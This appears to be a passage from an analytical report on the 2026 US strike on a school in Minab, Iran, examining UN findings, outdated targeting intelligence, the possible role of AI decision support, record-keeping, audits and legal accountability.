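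The most detailed official findings come from a United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran, which reported in September 2026. According to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces attacked the school, that the building was clearly civilian, and that the attack was a war crime. It found no evidence of military use. Lotz (2026), in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, quotes its conclusion that the United States "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. Anzalone (2026) reports in *UN Report* that the mission also rejected the idea that missiles meant for the base next door had hit the school by accident. On this account, somebody had wrongly chosen the school as the target.

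"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the mission also wrote to Washington three times and got no answer. The mission presumably had to judge what American commanders knew without seeing their files.

This may be why the reason for choosing the building is still unclear. AsiaOne writes that, according to the mission, the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Anzalone quotes the mission citing civil society groups that considered outdated intelligence the most likely explanation. Both could be true if someone thought that the building still belonged to the base and that the commander was in it. But the two errors call for different checks. A recent satellite picture would have shown the playground, while only a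 new report from a source on the ground could have shown whether the commander was there.

American officials have said little in public. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), told a House committee that the attack on the school "correlated" with an American strike, Lotz reports. President Trump said in June that "nobody did that on purpose". The Pentagon's investigating officer reportedly submitted findings in April, but by 23 October the Pentagon had not published them or announced a release date, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon planned to wait until after the November elections, according to the headline of Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

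The death toll is also uncertain. The UN mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, while the city's prosecutor counted 156. Amnesty International (2026) reports that the Iranian authorities gave a total of 168 in March, and that an internet blackout made checking difficult. Some news reports cite Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 teachers, but this looks like a misunderstanding, since 168 was the authorities' figure for all the dead. The mission's count is probably the best available because it is recent and comes from outside both governments.

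### What the anonymous sources add

Most of what is publicly known about how the warnings failed comes from anonymous sources. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reports that two of them, who had been briefed on the military's preliminary findings, told CNN that CENTCOM had created the target coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of such information as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

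In July 2026, more sources told CNN that the databases contained warnings about the age of the intelligence. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that the alerts were built into the platform staff use to prepare targets.

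More specific information apparently existed elsewhere. A source cited by The New Arab said that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes at the site, but that the findings never reached the database. The Decoder, a technology news site, writes that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school, which an analyst had reportedly made in a tool not linked to the targeting database. Both accounts may describe the same failure. The Decoder also mentions a delay in replacing the military's old target database, MIDB, with a newer one, MARS. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs both, did not directly address the flaws or the delay.

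If these accounts are right, the commanders received a general warning that the intelligence was old, but not the specific warning that this building was now a school. "Re-verify this entry" is much easier to dismiss than "an analyst says this is a school", especially if it appears on hundreds of entries. Linking the two tools might therefore have saved the children, but another general alert probably would not have.

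The sources may also have reasons to shift the blame, since intelligence staff look better if commanders ignored their warnings, and commanders if the agency gave them bad data. An American official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. That account fits the others, but it makes it harder to hold any one person responsible.

Some targeting experts hope that software could catch such errors by comparing target lists with public maps. Suppose 50 of 5,000 listed sites are no longer military, and the comparison flags 40 of them, along with 4% of the other 4,950. Analysts would have 238 sites to check. At 45 minutes each, this would take 20 reviewers about nine hours, compared with nearly 19 ten-hour days for the whole list. The comparison would still miss ten wrong entries. A flag should only lead to a closer look, because an enemy could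 mark an arms depot as a school on a public map. Even with these limits, the check would be worthwhile for a list that took years to compile.

In October 2015 the hospital in Kunduz was on the American no-strike list, but the aircrew that attacked it had taken off in a hurry without loading the list. General John Campbell, then the US commander in Afghanistan, said the crew sent the target's coordinates to a headquarters about a minute before firing. The headquarters had the list, but nobody there noticed that the coordinates matched the hospital's. At least 42 people died (Crootof, 2026, *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*). A computer can compare two sets of coordinates in a fraction of a second, so an automatic check at headquarters could have stopped the attack. In Minab the same check would have worked only if somebody had already put the school on the list.

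### Whether AI played a part in Minab

Many people immediately blamed AI for the strike, and more than 120 Democratic members of Congress asked the defense secretary how much the military had used it in Iran. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people and concludes that the early speculation was wrong. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed AI had helped with targeting but a human had made the final decision. However, EconoTimes notes that the unpublished inquiry leaves the role of AI unresolved.

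The two sides may mean different things by blaming AI. It could mean that a model classified a picture of the school as a military building. There is no public evidence of this, and the old database entry would explain the error without it. It could also mean that software took the old entry from the database, ranked it and matched it with a weapon, and that nobody looked at a recent picture of the building. This second explanation would fit what Semafor's sources say, since people would still have created the entry, failed to update it and approved the strike. The Pentagon has published nothing that confirms it or rules it out.

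Petraeus is probably right that a human made the final decision, but that doesn't show how much the human knew. If Holland Michel is right that software never makes a decision, one could say that a human made the final decision in every strike planned with decision support. An investigator would need to find out what the person who approved the strike saw on the screen, including whether it showed the age of the entry.

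Semafor also points out that automation allows more strikes, so it could repeat an error on a much larger scale. An analyst using an out-of-date map might choose one wrong building, while software using the same map for thousands of targets could select dozens, even if it interprets every image correctly.

### What a record should contain

Good records would settle much of the argument about Minab. They would show why the building was on the list, which warnings appeared and who dismissed them. To judge whether the people involved understood an output well enough to act on it, a later reviewer would need at least this:

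| Entry | Example | What a reviewer could find out |
|---|---|---|
| The output, the software version and the settings | "Barracks, priority 2", version 4.1, cut-off 0.5 | Whether this version had a known fault |
| The age of each input | Picture: today. Last check of the building's use: 2013 | Whether anyone could have noticed a change |
| Known limits and warnings on the screen | "Entry not verified since 2013" | What the officer knew, or could have known |
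| Checks made | "Second drone at 10:40, saw children in the yard" | Whether the check could have exposed the error |
| Time taken | File opened at 10:12, decision at 10:51 | Whether the officer had time to read the file |
| The decision, the reasons and the names | "Rejected, building in civilian use" | Who decided, and on what grounds |

The army has to save the inputs as they were at the time of the decision. If somebody corrects the database after a strike and the system keeps only the latest version, a reviewer will find an accurate entry and wonder how anyone could have made the mistake. The army also has to save the output, because some models, including many language models, can give a different answer when a reviewer runs them again.

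Records should also cover rejected recommendations. Without them, nobody can work out how often officers overrule the software or whether they were right. A file of only approved strikes also leaves out near misses, such as the children in the yard in the example above, which an army could learn from without anyone being harmed.

Two minutes of paperwork for each of 1,000 outputs a day would take more than 33 hours of staff time. Software can log most of the record automatically, including the version, dates, warnings and times, so the officer has to write only the reasons and any checks made outside the system, such as a phone call to a scout.

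Somebody also has to read the record soon enough to prevent the next mistake. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the site of the school. Within a week, according to Cohen, it had completed the first two stages of its usual damage assessment. But by early July nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. CENTCOM had also given only a handful of officers access to the interviews with those involved, although commanders still launching strikes could have learned from the interviews.

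The American official who spoke to CNN defended this decision, saying that the investigation replaced the third stage because the case needed people from outside the agencies involved in the strike. Another of CNN's sources said that both could have gone ahead at the same time. An independent investigation justifies keeping witnesses away from people who might influence them, but not withholding the lesson that old entries need checking. The military could have sent that lesson to every planning team without naming anyone.

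Aviation has long dealt with a similar conflict. International rules make preventing accidents the sole purpose of an air accident investigation, and keep proceedings to assign blame separate. People may speak more openly if their words are less likely to be used to punish them. An army could separate the two in the same way, but it would still need an inquiry into possible crimes, with access to the original logs.

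### How records turn into box-ticking

A form designed to make people think can become something they fill in just to continue. Suppose an officer has to tick "yes" next to "Have you verified the target?" before the software will proceed. After a few hundred targets, the officer will probably tick it without reading. The record will then show every target as verified, which could be worse than no record because it looks like evidence.

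If the system prefills a reason such as "consistent with the pattern of military activity", many officers will accept it, and a reviewer will find the same sentence in 400 files. A language model could word the reason differently in each file, but this would only make it harder for the reviewer to tell that the officers hadn't written the reasons, which would be no more informative. The reasons are useful only if the person who decided gives them before the outcome is known.

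Auditors can look in the logs for signs that a team has stopped checking a system's recommendations. Suppose earlier checks suggest that 5% of the recommendations are wrong, and the team has approved 300 in a row. If the team were catching even half of the wrong ones, it should have rejected seven or eight. The chance that it would reject none is 0.975^300, or about one in 2,000. Either the system has become much better, or the team has stopped checking. Auditors can find out which by examining a sample of the 300 or by planting some errors.

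Approval times also help show whether officers read the files. If reading a file takes at least two minutes and officers approved most of them within 15 seconds, they can't have read those files. But once officers know that auditors check the times, some will leave files open without reading them. Auditors therefore shouldn't rely on any single sign, and it helps if they can ask an officer about a decision from last week and check whether the explanation fits the file.

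A question with no standard answer is harder to answer without thinking. An army could ask the officer to write down which fact, if wrong, would change the decision, and how they know it is right. For the school, that fact would have been that the building still belonged to the base, and the only evidence was apparently an old entry. People will write less carefully when they are busy, so an army might ask this question only for strikes near civilians, and have someone outside the chain of command read a random sample of the answers.

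Warnings, like forms, can become a formality. If an officer can dismiss an alert with one click, doing so becomes a habit. The software could keep a target off the strike list until someone has checked it again, or until a named commander has overruled the warning and given a reason. Commanders would object if this blocked half the targets in the database on the eve of a war. But that many blocked targets would be a sign that the database was unfit to support the war plan, and commanders would find this out before the first strike.

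### Who answers for an error

Governments often describe strikes on civilians in words that suggest bad luck. Crootof points out that the United States called the 2015 hospital attack a "tragic incident", and an August 2021 strike in Afghanistan that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, a "tragic mistake". She considers such errors preventable and blames the Pentagon for them. When software is involved, governments can also offer the excuse that the system malfunctioned in a way nobody could have foreseen.

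With learned models, this excuse will often be partly true. The developers can't predict which picture their model will get wrong, the officer relied on a system that had passed its tests, and the commander relied on the officer. Each can truthfully say they didn't expect this error. If that were enough to excuse them, an army could avoid responsibility for almost any mistake by using software that nobody understands.

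Even if nobody expected a strike on this school, people can foresee a kind of error without foreseeing the particular case. If each of 1,000 target entries had a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, independently of the others, there would be a 63% chance that at least one was wrong. Anyone who approves a list that long should expect mistakes in it and is responsible for deciding how much checking to require.

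People can also be responsible for relying on something they couldn't assess. A driver who sets off in a car with untested brakes can't escape blame by saying that the brakes failed unexpectedly. Similarly, a commander who approves a strike without knowing how old the data are, or whether anyone has tested the software in such conditions, has taken a risk with other people's lives. Although the commander may not have known that the output was wrong, they knew or should have known that they had no good reason to trust it.

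This argument can be unfair to people at the bottom of the chain. An officer with 36 seconds per target and no access to the original data may have had no real way to check, and refusing an order can have serious consequences. The blame should then fall mainly on those who bought the system, set the pace or left the two tools unconnected. For this to work, an army has to decide beforehand who is responsible for each item, such as the age of a label or the link between two databases. Otherwise everyone can say the problem was somebody else's responsibility.

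The degree of fault also depends on what people knew. A negligent person fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed, while a reckless person knows of a substantial risk and goes ahead anyway. The UN mission concluded that the United States had been reckless in Minab. Courts disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a conviction. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for attacks on civilians in the Galić case, but the International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge.

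Punishing only people who knew about a risk could create a bad incentive. Overruling a warning leaves evidence that the commander knew about the risk, so some commanders might prefer systems that produce fewer warnings. To prevent this, an army would have to hold people at fault for switching off warnings or approving targets without asking how old the information is.

Reviewers also have to be careful about hindsight. A warning that looks obvious after a school has been destroyed may have been one of thousands on the day. Reviewers would need to know how many entries had the same warning, how long a check would have taken and what harm the delay would have done. If the reports about Minab are right, the commanders would find it hard to defend themselves on these grounds. The building could not move, the attackers chose the day the war began, and the school's playground had been visible on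 Google Earth since 2017.

A state can owe compensation even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Under international law, it is responsible for what its armed forces do, and failing to take feasible precautions is a breach whether or not anyone intended harm. To show that the United States was responsible, the families in Minab would therefore not have to prove which officer dismissed which warning. But they would struggle to find a court that could hear their claim, because states are generally immune from lawsuits in other countries' courts.
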